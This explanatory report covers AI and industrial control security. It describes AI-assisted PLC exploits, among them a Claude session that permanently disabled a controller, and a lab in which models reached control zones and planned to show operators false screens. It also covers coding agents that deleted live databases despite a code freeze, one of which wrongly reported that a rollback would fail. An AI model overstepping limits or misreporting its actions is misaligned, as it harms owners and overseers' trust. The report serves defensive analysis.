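On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA jointly published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), about attackers who were using AI-written scripts against these controllers. The S7 series is a family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used in factories, energy and water. The table separates what the agencies observed from what they inferred or feared.

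| Status | Activity or effect |
| --- | --- |
| Observed | Attackers look for controllers that are exposed to the internet, get in where the login is weak or still on its default setting, and read and write the controller's memory with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools |
| Inferred | They are probably refining their tools and studying their targets to prepare for disruption |
| Feared | Stopped processes, damaged equipment, injuries after tampering with safety systems, knock-on effects at other sites |

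The agencies don't name the attackers or describe any physical damage from this campaign. Their list of targeted models includes safety controllers, the kind of equipment the Triton attackers tried to reprogram, but that doesn't mean anyone has tampered with a safety function this time.

Other attacks that summer did have physical effects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers changed passwords at water utilities in 12 states and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended service or had sewage floods. These attacks provide little evidence about AI, since they targeted exposed controllers that an intruder could disrupt without sophisticated tools.

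Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security. Proctor thinks attackers who once lacked expertise now need only time, and less and less of it. The advisory supports his point about expertise, because the agencies say AI greatly reduces the skill needed to write a working script. They also say it reduces the time needed, but don't say by how much.

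### Adapting an exploit to another controller

An exploit is a program or set of commands that takes advantage of a flaw. The security company Forescout already had a working exploit for a known 2021 flaw in one WAGO PLC, and wanted to know whether AI could adapt it to a similar model.

A researcher worked with Claude to attack a real controller. The first model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could crash the controller but not take control of it. The researcher switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped it out of several dead ends. The final stage took a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. After solving the main problem, Claude wrote two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. The researcher then asked for a version that would allow lasting remote control, and one of Claude's attempts permanently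 disabled the controller.

The equipment was realistic, and Forescout did not have the source code of the controller's software. In other respects the test was easier than a real attack, because Claude started with an exploit for a similar controller, worked with an expert and could reach the controller directly, with no firewall in between. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI saves an expert time, or that a beginner could have succeeded.

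The attempt ended with a ruined controller, which is less reassuring. A spy would count that as a failure, but the attackers in Poland destroyed controllers on purpose, so crude code that ruins the device would have been good enough for them.

### Booz Allen's laboratory plant

The consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI models much more freedom. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its networks were divided into zones, as in a working plant. Booz Allen told the models which network address ranges to work in, but gave them no engineering documents or advice about OT.

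The models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to reaching the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure. In the last scenario, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

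One model found a SCADA gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. It concluded that it could send them commands while showing false information on the operators' screens. Stuxnet's makers combined the same two capabilities for one particular plant, using detailed knowledge of its equipment.

This laboratory resembled a real plant more closely than Forescout's single controller did. But the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so the result applies best to plants with the weaknesses that attackers found in Poland. Firewalls and security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run and excludes the time an attacker would need to breach the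 outer network.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a suite of AI security products called Vellox, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* presents the speed of AI attacks as the reason to buy it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that a leading model can now carry out a whole attack on a real network by itself. This is consistent with Dragos's account, which covered what criminals and spies had done by May, not what the best models could do in August. Plant owners can't count on a long delay between the best models gaining an ability and attackers using it.

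### Why plants patch slowly

Patching a PLC usually means restarting it, and a plant that runs day and night may be able to do that only during a planned shutdown. The US agencies ask owners to patch critical flaws as soon as possible, but also to test every update away from the live plant and check that it works with equipment from their other suppliers. Owners may also have to wait for a vendor's approval.

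Measurements of how long plants take to patch are hard to find. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Warns AI-Enabled Cyberthreats Outpacing Defenses in New Report* says "weeks", but that figure describes security teams in general and comes from a company that sells defences. A consultant told Evripidou and Watson that a plant may be unable to patch a device for five years, but this was a possible case, not an average. The flaw in Forescout's test was about five years old and the company still thought it worth warning owners about, which suggests that patching can take that long.

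### A yearly shutdown and a five-day exploit

Suppose a plant shuts down once every T days and needs s days to test a patch. If the maker publishes a flaw and its patch less than s days before a shutdown, the plant has to wait for the next one. The total wait is then anything from s to T + s days. If attackers have an exploit after e days, and e is no longer than the testing time, the plant is exposed for an average of

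T/2 + s − e days.

With a yearly shutdown, 30 days of testing and an exploit after 5 days, the average is 182.5 + 30 − 5, or about 208 days. If attackers need longer than the testing time, some patches are installed before the exploit exists, and the average becomes (T + s − e)² / 2T. The table compares a slow attacker with a fast one.

| Shutdowns | Average exposure if the exploit takes 90 days | Average exposure if it takes 5 days |
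| --- | --- | --- |
| Once a year | 127 days | 208 days |
| Every three months | 5 days | 71 days |

The plant that shuts down once a year was already exposed for months, and faster exploits lengthen that exposure by less than two-thirds. The plant that shuts down every three months used to patch almost as quickly as attackers could build an exploit, and its exposure grows about thirteenfold. AI therefore removes most of the advantage of shutting down more often.

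The five-day figure is an assumption. Forescout took several days starting from a working exploit, and an attacker without one might need much longer. Many attackers don't need an exploit, because they can log in with a default password on the first day.

### What disconnection and filtering buy

An owner who can't patch a controller can still make it harder to reach. Suppose that, once an exploit exists, attackers have a 2 per cent chance each month of disabling a controller that is exposed to the internet. If the owner disconnects it, they have to get through the office network first, and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choices compare:

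- **Yearly shutdown, still online:** over 208 days, the risk is 1 − 0.98^6.8, or about 13 per cent.
- **Shutdown every three months, still online:** over 71 days, it is about 5 per cent.
- **Yearly shutdown, disconnected before the exploit is ready:** over 208 days, it is about 1.4 per cent.

On these assumptions, disconnecting the controller is worth more than three extra shutdowns a year.

Disconnecting also changes whether an emergency shutdown makes sense. If a successful attack would cost $5 million, the expected loss is about $650,000 for the yearly plant that stays online and $70,000 for the one that disconnects. An extra shutdown that costs $300,000 is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Where the flaw could get someone killed, such as one in a safety controller that an intruder can reach, owners should fix it or stop the process regardless of this calculation.

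Disconnecting a controller can stop its supplier from diagnosing faults remotely, because suppliers often use the same connection. Owners may not know that the connection exists. The US agencies say that outside contractors sometimes have remote access to PLCs without the owner realising that this exposes them. Owners therefore first need to list their controllers and trace every route to them.

Filtering keeps the connection but allows only approved computers to use it. The agencies recommend that PLCs accept programming only from authorised engineering workstations, and that owners switch on the controllers' write protection. Filtering is weak against attackers who control an approved computer, as they did at Petro Rabigh, where they had taken over an engineering workstation. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a filter would have had to allow traffic from the SCADA gateway, which was connected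 to 14 devices. Where the office only needs to read data, a one-way gateway avoids this problem.

Most of these changes don't require the plant to stop. They still need a management-of-change review, because a bad firewall rule could cut a link that the process depends on. That review needs to take days instead of months.

Slow, scheduled changes also help security. The agencies advise owners to look for commands that alter a controller outside a maintenance window or without a matching work order. At a plant that changes its PLCs twice a year, such a command stands out immediately.

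### Whether plants need AI defences to keep up

Booz Allen argues that people are too slow to stop such attacks. In its research for one of its Vellox products, a human security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while an automated attacker took over the network in six minutes. That was an office network, and the company was testing its own product. Still, a plant whose staff need 45 minutes to approve a response couldn't have stopped the 16-minute laboratory run either.

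Forescout makes a more careful version of the argument. It expects defences that need human approval for every step to fall behind, so it wants owners to decide in advance which responses to leave to software, within what limits, and how to reverse them. But it thinks an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment is a more immediate risk than an agent that decides to attack. In Forescout's own experiment, for example, Claude was following the researcher's instructions when it destroyed the controller.

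The harm from a wrong response depends on the process. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental agent that decides whether to reboot a live process from six counts of network traffic. Suppose such an agent restarts the PLC at the waterworks by mistake, and the inlet valve stays shut for ten minutes. The town uses 13 cubic metres of water and the tank level falls by 13 centimetres, which does no harm. If the same PLC also controls the chlorine and the water keeps flowing, the town receives 13 cubic metres of untreated water.

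False alarms also stop production. If a defence stops a plant by mistake five times a year and each restart takes eight hours, the plant loses 40 hours of production a year. The defence would have to prevent one 30-day outage every 18 years to make up for this lost time. An attacker who learned what triggers the defence could also use it to shut the plant down without reaching a controller.

Cutting the network link between the office and the plant is much better suited to automation. With the link cut, the PLCs keep running, the operators keep their screens, and someone can restore the link by hand. Five false alarms a year would mean losing a few hours of remote data. The defence only needs permission to cut the link, not to send commands to the controllers, so an intruder who took it over couldn't use it to move a valve.

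Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security vendor OPSWAT, who thinks owners should concentrate on removing attackers' routes to critical systems instead of on better AI detection. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. A good password stopped Claude at Monterrey, the Siemens campaign depends on controllers that are exposed or poorly separated from other networks, and the models in the laboratory made heavy use of default passwords. A plant that fixes these weaknesses has less need for a defence that reacts within minutes, though an intruder could still find another way in.

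Defenders can also use AI where a mistake would do little harm. The experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) expect it to help protect systems that have long been hard to secure. Forescout suggests using it to read security advisories, examine controllers' software and find exposed devices, with people checking the results. If this cut patch testing from 30 days to 10, average exposure would fall from 71 days to 51 at the plant that shuts down every three months, but would still be 188 days at the plant that shuts down once a year.

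## Faulty updates and coding agents: what happens under software-industry habits

Attackers who use AI put pressure on plants to change their software faster. Those changes are slow largely because of the formal management-of-change process. Many software companies release often and fix faults afterwards. Their failures since 2024 show what a plant would risk by doing the same, though some of their methods would suit a plant well.

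### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes a sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor, which expected 20 input fields, and the update, which provided 21. As a result, the sensor read past the end of a list in memory and crashed Windows. Earlier updates for the same feature had worked because none of them made the sensor check the 21st field.

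The company had a careful release process, but only for the sensor program itself. According to CrowdStrike (2024), it runs automated and manual tests on each new version, installs it on its own computers, and then releases it to customers in stages. The July update was a data file that specified what the sensor should look for, and CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay a version behind. A plant's review would have to cover any file that can change what a machine does, whatever the supplier calls it.

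CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. About 99 per cent of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. It now releases such files in stages, checks the number of fields, and gives customers more control over when they receive updates.

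A staged release works best for faults that show up immediately. Two hours would be too short to notice that an AI model had become slightly worse at advising on chlorine.

### Coding agents that deleted live databases

Software teams sometimes declare a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a code freeze in force while testing a coding agent from Replit. The agent still deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

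The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had access to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The agent also produced a message saying that it had panicked. Investigators should rely on the command log instead, because a model's explanation of its own actions can be wrong, as its advice about the rollback was.

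In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor did similar damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

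According to Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the agent found a long-lived access token, which works like a password, and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's servers. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the direct command took effect immediately. The token also covered the customer's whole account (Railway, 2026), so an agent on a routine task had authority over all of it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. A plant could have the same weakness if its control-room screen requires confirmation before a dangerous command but an old maintenance port does not.

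### Amazon's disputed outage

Companies don't always agree that an agent was the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its Kiro coding agent make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It also called the Financial Times's claim of a second outage entirely false.

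The two accounts of the December interruption are compatible, since someone gave the agent too much access and the agent used it destructively. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage, but The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had an operator's permissions with no mandatory peer review. Among other changes, Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems, which is also a basic part of a plant's management of change.

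### Patching in a hurry

A series of outages in November 2026 prompted questions about the effects of rushed changes. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams that don't have time to test patches for all the AI-discovered flaws they need to fix. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such flaws alongside 3,000 of its own staff. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to outages at US banks and on an internal network at the National Security Agency.

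It is less clear that AI caused the rest. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found that companies' explanations mostly involved patching but that the outages seemed otherwise unrelated. Microsoft, for example, cited a months-old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. Also, only three major outages had occurred in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

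The failure at the US aviation regulator was the most like one at an industrial plant. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that a router problem disrupted aircraft communications and radar data and led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. The regulator said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Plants also have plenty of old equipment, so an owner who skips tests to install patches faster may cause the outage the patches were meant to prevent.

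### One software change at the waterworks

An engineer at the waterworks wants the PLC to hold the town's tank at 3 metres instead of 2.8, by adding a term that keeps growing while the level is low. For each metre of shortfall, the valve would open by a further 1 percentage point every minute. The change is a few lines of code, and it goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The engineer writes down what will change, why, and which equipment it affects.
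2. **Hazard review.** An operator asks what happens during repairs. If a crew shuts off the inlet for an hour while the level is a metre low, the new term grows by 60 percentage points. When the tank has refilled to 3 metres, the valve will still be at least 60 per cent open, although the town needs only 20, and the level will keep rising. The engineer adds a rule that stops the term from growing while the inlet is shut off.
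3. **Offline test.** The engineer runs the new program on a spare PLC connected to a simulated tank, and tries the hour-long repair, a stuck sensor and a power cut.
4. **Approval.** A manager who did not write the program signs for that exact file.
5. **Installation.** The engineer saves the old program and loads the new one on a quiet morning, with a colleague standing at the valve.
6. **Way back.** The team has agreed in advance that if the level passes 3.2 metres, the operator will take manual control of the valve and the engineer will reload the old program.

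Afterwards the engineer updates the drawings and the operators' instructions. The whole process might take weeks. But a few hours of monitoring after the release would have missed the fault the operator found, because it would have appeared only during the first long repair, perhaps months later.

### The same steps for a hosted AI model

Now suppose the waterworks uses a language model on the supplier's computers to advise its operators, and the supplier updates the model.

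| Step | What can go wrong | What the plant would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The supplier decides on the change and may not announce it | Notice of every change, including changes to filters and hidden instructions |
| Hazard review | The supplier publishes average scores, and nobody can read the new model line by line | A list of known failures and changes in behaviour |
| Offline test | The new version goes live before the plant can try it | Early access, with time to run the plant's own tests |
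| Approval | The manager approves a product name that may refer to a different model next month | A fixed version number |
| Installation | The supplier switches customers over on its own schedule | A switch that the plant controls |
| Way back | The supplier has withdrawn the old version | Continued access to the old version, or a fallback without AI |

Developers often let business customers choose a fixed version, which solves the approval and installation problems for as long as that version is available. But a fixed version may not prevent every change. In the CrowdStrike case, customers who had held back the main program still received the faulty data file. An AI supplier could similarly change the filter that checks a model's answers without changing the model.

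Even with early access, a model is harder to test than a PLC because its answers vary. If it gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten, so the plant has to ask each important question many times. It has to repeat this for every new version, since each one needs its own reliability record.

Suppliers also withdraw models long before a plant replaces its controllers. In 2025 Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. At that rate, a controller that lasts 15 years would outlast about eight successive models.

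Sixty days' notice is also short for a plant. Suppose the model is so closely tied to the controls that the owner can replace it only during a yearly shutdown, after 30 days of tests. The shutdown would have to fall in the last 30 days of the notice period, which has about an 8 per cent chance of happening (30 / 365). Otherwise, the plant would have to schedule an extra shutdown or run without the model. An owner can avoid forced retirement by running a model on the plant's own computers, but then has to maintain it and go without the supplier's later fixes.

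### A safety argument for a robot maker's coding agent

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what a safety-critical company would need before it used a coding agent. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing safety experts and managers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots.

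The team started with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). RobotCorp couldn't rely on this argument because it depended on Google's internal oversight, which customers don't get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp would not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million.

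The team therefore drafted its own case to show that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use is below 1 in 10,000. The approval applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the new combination passes the tests. Two people review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, so that it can't sway them. Software also checks the agent's whole history of contributions, because harmful code could be spread across several harmless-looking changes. Finally, the robots have physical limits that no code can override.

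Much of the case is still a plan. The team marked the evidence for the new code checks as "to be gathered" and had not derived the 1 in 10,000 target. It changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. It recognised that switching off the agent would not remove bad code from robots already in customers' factories.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of other safety-critical parts do. The safety case would state the conditions of use, the known ways the model fails and the test results for an identified version. This would fill several gaps in the table above. However, their detailed argument covers only scheming and leaves ordinary mistakes to a separate safety case. Nothing in the reports on Replit and PocketOS suggests that those agents were scheming, so a plant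 would need the safety case for ordinary mistakes at least as much.

### What plants could adopt from software companies

Software companies have good reasons to prefer small, frequent releases. Suppose each change has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault. A plant that saves up ten changes for its yearly shutdown has an 18 per cent chance of installing at least one fault (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If it does, its engineers have to search ten changes to find the cause. Releasing the changes one at a time produces as many faults on average, but engineers can easily tell which change caused each one. Plants could do this with software they can update without shutting down, such as reporting tools and AI advisers.

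A company with 20 pumping stations could also copy staged releases by updating one station first and watching it for a month. An owner with only one plant can ask to be in the last group to receive the supplier's update, or run the new model beside the old one and compare their advice before anyone acts on it.

Automatic rollback is riskier at a plant than in an office. If a new program has overfilled the tank, the old one will restart at a water level it may never have handled. It is safer to have a serious fault trigger the plant's simple fallback controls and let an engineer decide when to reload the old program. Railway's 48-hour delay would work for deleting backups or old PLC programs, but not for an emergency valve, which has to move immediately.

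Plants should adopt open post-mortems, in which a company publishes what went wrong. CrowdStrike apologised and, 18 days after the crash, released a 12-page technical analysis. Amazon disclosed that one outage in its online shop involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Any plant with old drawings could learn from that. But the public waited more than seven months for an account of the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant. Owners may worry about lawsuits or helping attackers, but they can leave out network details or share the report only within their industry.

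Some software teams also restrict what their agents may do. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an Amazon team whose agent investigates alarms and leaves the decision to an engineer. One night it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. This is the team's own success story, on a blog that promotes the product. Still, 96.9 per cent of the agent's actions only read data, which a plant could allow through a one-way gateway. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares agents that respond to such alarms to automation in a control system, because both act to keep a system healthy. On that view, the other 3.1 per cent of actions need the same review as a change to a PLC.

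## Learned controllers at Google and ENEOS Materials: AI within fixed limits

Some companies already let AI change the settings of physical equipment without prior human approval. Plant engineers usually refuse to give control to a program whose behaviour can't be fully specified in advance, which rules out neural networks. Google made an exception for cooling its data centres, and the Japanese synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials made one for a distillation column. Both companies set limits on what the AI could do and let it learn how to run the equipment within those limits.

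None of this is frontier AI. The models do one task each and output settings for equipment, not text.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. As Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain, the operators learned some useful practices from it but found that applying its advice took too much effort. They asked for the same savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, in a repeating cycle:

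1. Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards combinations that would break the operators' limits, and those whose effects it can't predict with confidence.
4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
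5. The local control system checks the settings against its own limits and then applies them.
6. If the AI breaks a limit or an operator switches it off, the site returns to conventional rules.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them in a single phrase. The table pairs each with a fault it could guard against.

| Mechanism | Fault it could guard against |
| --- | --- |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Conditions unlike the training data |
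| Two separate checks of every action | A faulty instruction from the cloud |
| Continuous monitoring of the limits | An approved action with an unexpected effect |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | Operators who notice too late |
| Smooth transfer of control | A sudden jump in settings during the switch |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection that nobody notices |
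| Conventional rules as a backup | An AI that is unavailable or switched off |
| Human override at any time | Anything else that worries an operator |

The local check also helps with security, because an intruder who took over the cloud program could still choose only permitted settings. But if both checks rely on the same sensors, false readings like those at Natanz would get past both.

Google limited the AI to a narrower range than it could have allowed and accepted smaller savings. It planned to widen the range later. At an industrial plant, each widening would need a management-of-change review, even if the software had not changed.

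Google reported that the energy saved per unit of cooling rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured the savings against the sites' own performance before AI control, so changes in equipment or demand may explain part of the improvement.

### A better-controlled test in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar program at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of actions which ones score best, in this case by using the least energy. Most of the researchers worked for DeepMind or Google, and the rest for Trane, which provided the conventional controls.

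For three months, the AI and Trane's controls took turns running each site, switching every day. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI cut energy use by 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. It saved least in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already running near full capacity and there was little left to optimise.

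This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, although neither test covered a full year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two tests as field experiments, not as proof of a lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because their system may only predict and optimise. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to Google's. Whether it is called reinforcement learning makes little difference to a plant owner, since a neural network's predictions determine the settings either way.

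Writing down the limits was difficult. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The program could always obey the limits on settings, but it could only predict whether the sensor readings would stay within theirs, and it broke those limits about as often as the conventional controls did.

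Some of the limits conflicted, which occasionally left the program with no permitted action. Others barred it from settings that the conventional controls already used. The researchers and Trane had to find and fix these cases one by one.

An early version of the model did not account for how its own actions affected energy use. The conventional controls had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the model had learned to predict energy use from other readings, such as the weather. Its predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. The researchers found the fault by testing the model on relationships that engineers already understood, such as the extra energy it takes to run two chillers when demand is low enough for one. They eventually had a few dozen of these tests, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a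 new model. Industrial plants could test any model that recommends settings in the same way.

The program estimated uncertainty by comparing the predictions of ten neural networks. All ten could make the same wrong prediction, just as two copies of one model could.

The temperature sensors inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the shared water pipe, where the temperature limit was 45°F (7.2°C). The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But if the chiller's sensors were accurate, the AI had learned to exceed the real limit by 2°F. An optimiser tends to push a plant up to its limits, so the sensors used to enforce those limits need regular calibration.

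The model also retrained every day, and about 5 per cent of its decisions were experiments with promising actions whose results were uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. Under the rules for safety software described earlier, each daily version would need a new reliability record. Trane and the building managers were relying on the limits and the fallback, since nobody could have approved each model in detail. This is reasonable in a shopping centre, where a mistake makes the building too warm, but a waterworks that let an AI experiment with chlorine would need much stronger protection.

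An operator had to flip a switch before the building accepted the AI's settings. The building returned to conventional control automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Google and Trane could also stop the AI whenever its choices worried them, but only Trane could switch it back on.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. A distillation column separates it from substances with similar boiling points. At one column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The weather kept disturbing the process, and conventional automation had failed to control it.

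Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. He said the company had looked for a task that still needed frequent human action and left alone the controls that already worked. The control-system maker Yokogawa supplied the AI and trained it on a simulator of the column.

Before the AI could move a valve, engineers checked what it would have done in past conditions, using data that included periods when something had gone wrong. Yokogawa (2022) reports that they also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's suggestions and entered the ones they accepted by hand. With one adjustment every 15 minutes, they had about 17,500 chances to judge it. Google's operators had found this kind of work too laborious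 to continue indefinitely, but ENEOS Materials used it only as a temporary test.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Sakura said, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its actions, and the existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained active. Staff had a plan for AI malfunctions and could return to conventional operation at any time.

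Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had no worries about the trial, but one recalled several phone calls from operators asking if it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In a plant where anyone may stop unsafe work, operators should know beforehand that they can stop the AI without asking.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after about a year of further testing. According to Yokogawa (2023), the system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and worked despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. When Sakura gave his talk in 2026, the AI had run the column for more than four years, and he attributed no problems to the model.

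By the formula used earlier for safety systems, 35 days without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the AI fails less than once in 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, would show that it fails less than once in 16 months. SIL 1 would require 300,000 hours without a failure, but the AI doesn't need to meet that standard because it isn't a safety system.

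The 16-month figure is also valid only if the model stayed the same. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the interview with plant staff describes a new version that went into use in April 2022, also after a shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but the version probably changed at least once during the four-year record.

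All the evidence on this plant comes from the two companies. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's conference. Four years of continued use by a customer is still better evidence than a short demonstration. The 40 per cent saving is harder to assess, because it compares the AI with manual control of one column that was unusually hard to run.

The fallback may also weaken over time. Operators who adjusted the valves every 15 minutes got about 35,000 chances a year to practise, whereas new staff may never have adjusted them.

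### From one column to a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, kept the plant's existing safety functions and extended the AI's control in three phases.

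Early results showed 10 to 15 per cent less use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 per cent less use of electricity. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not say how long the test lasted or how it made the comparison. The savings figures are therefore only weakly supported, but the announcement is good evidence that a major oil company will let AI control a core process.

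The technology is becoming a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control and goes on sale in Japan on 19 November 2026. Buyers will still have to work out the limits for each process. The first ENEOS Materials project took a year and a half, and Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf algorithm worked without major changes.

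### A bounded controller at the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks lets an AI choose the set point for the level of the town's tank. Every 15 minutes the AI proposes a value p, and a short program in the PLC calculates the new set point from the old one, s:

s_new = min(U, s + r, max(L, s − r, p)),

where L and U are the lowest and highest permitted levels and r is the largest permitted step. Engineers choose L = 1 metre, U = 3 metres and r = 0.1 metres.

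A fault makes the AI propose 4.5 metres when the set point is 2.8. The PLC raises the set point to 2.9 metres, then to 3.0, and goes no higher whatever the AI proposes. If the inlet valve then jams open, the separate sensor and second valve still stop the water at 3.5 metres.

The step limit gives operators more time to catch a mistake. Suppose the AI wrongly proposes 1 metre instead. If the town uses 80 cubic metres an hour and the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, the water could fall to that level in two and a quarter hours with the inlet shut. With the limit of 0.1 metres every 15 minutes, it would take four and a half hours. The limit would also slow a correct response to a burst pipe, so operators need to be able to override it.

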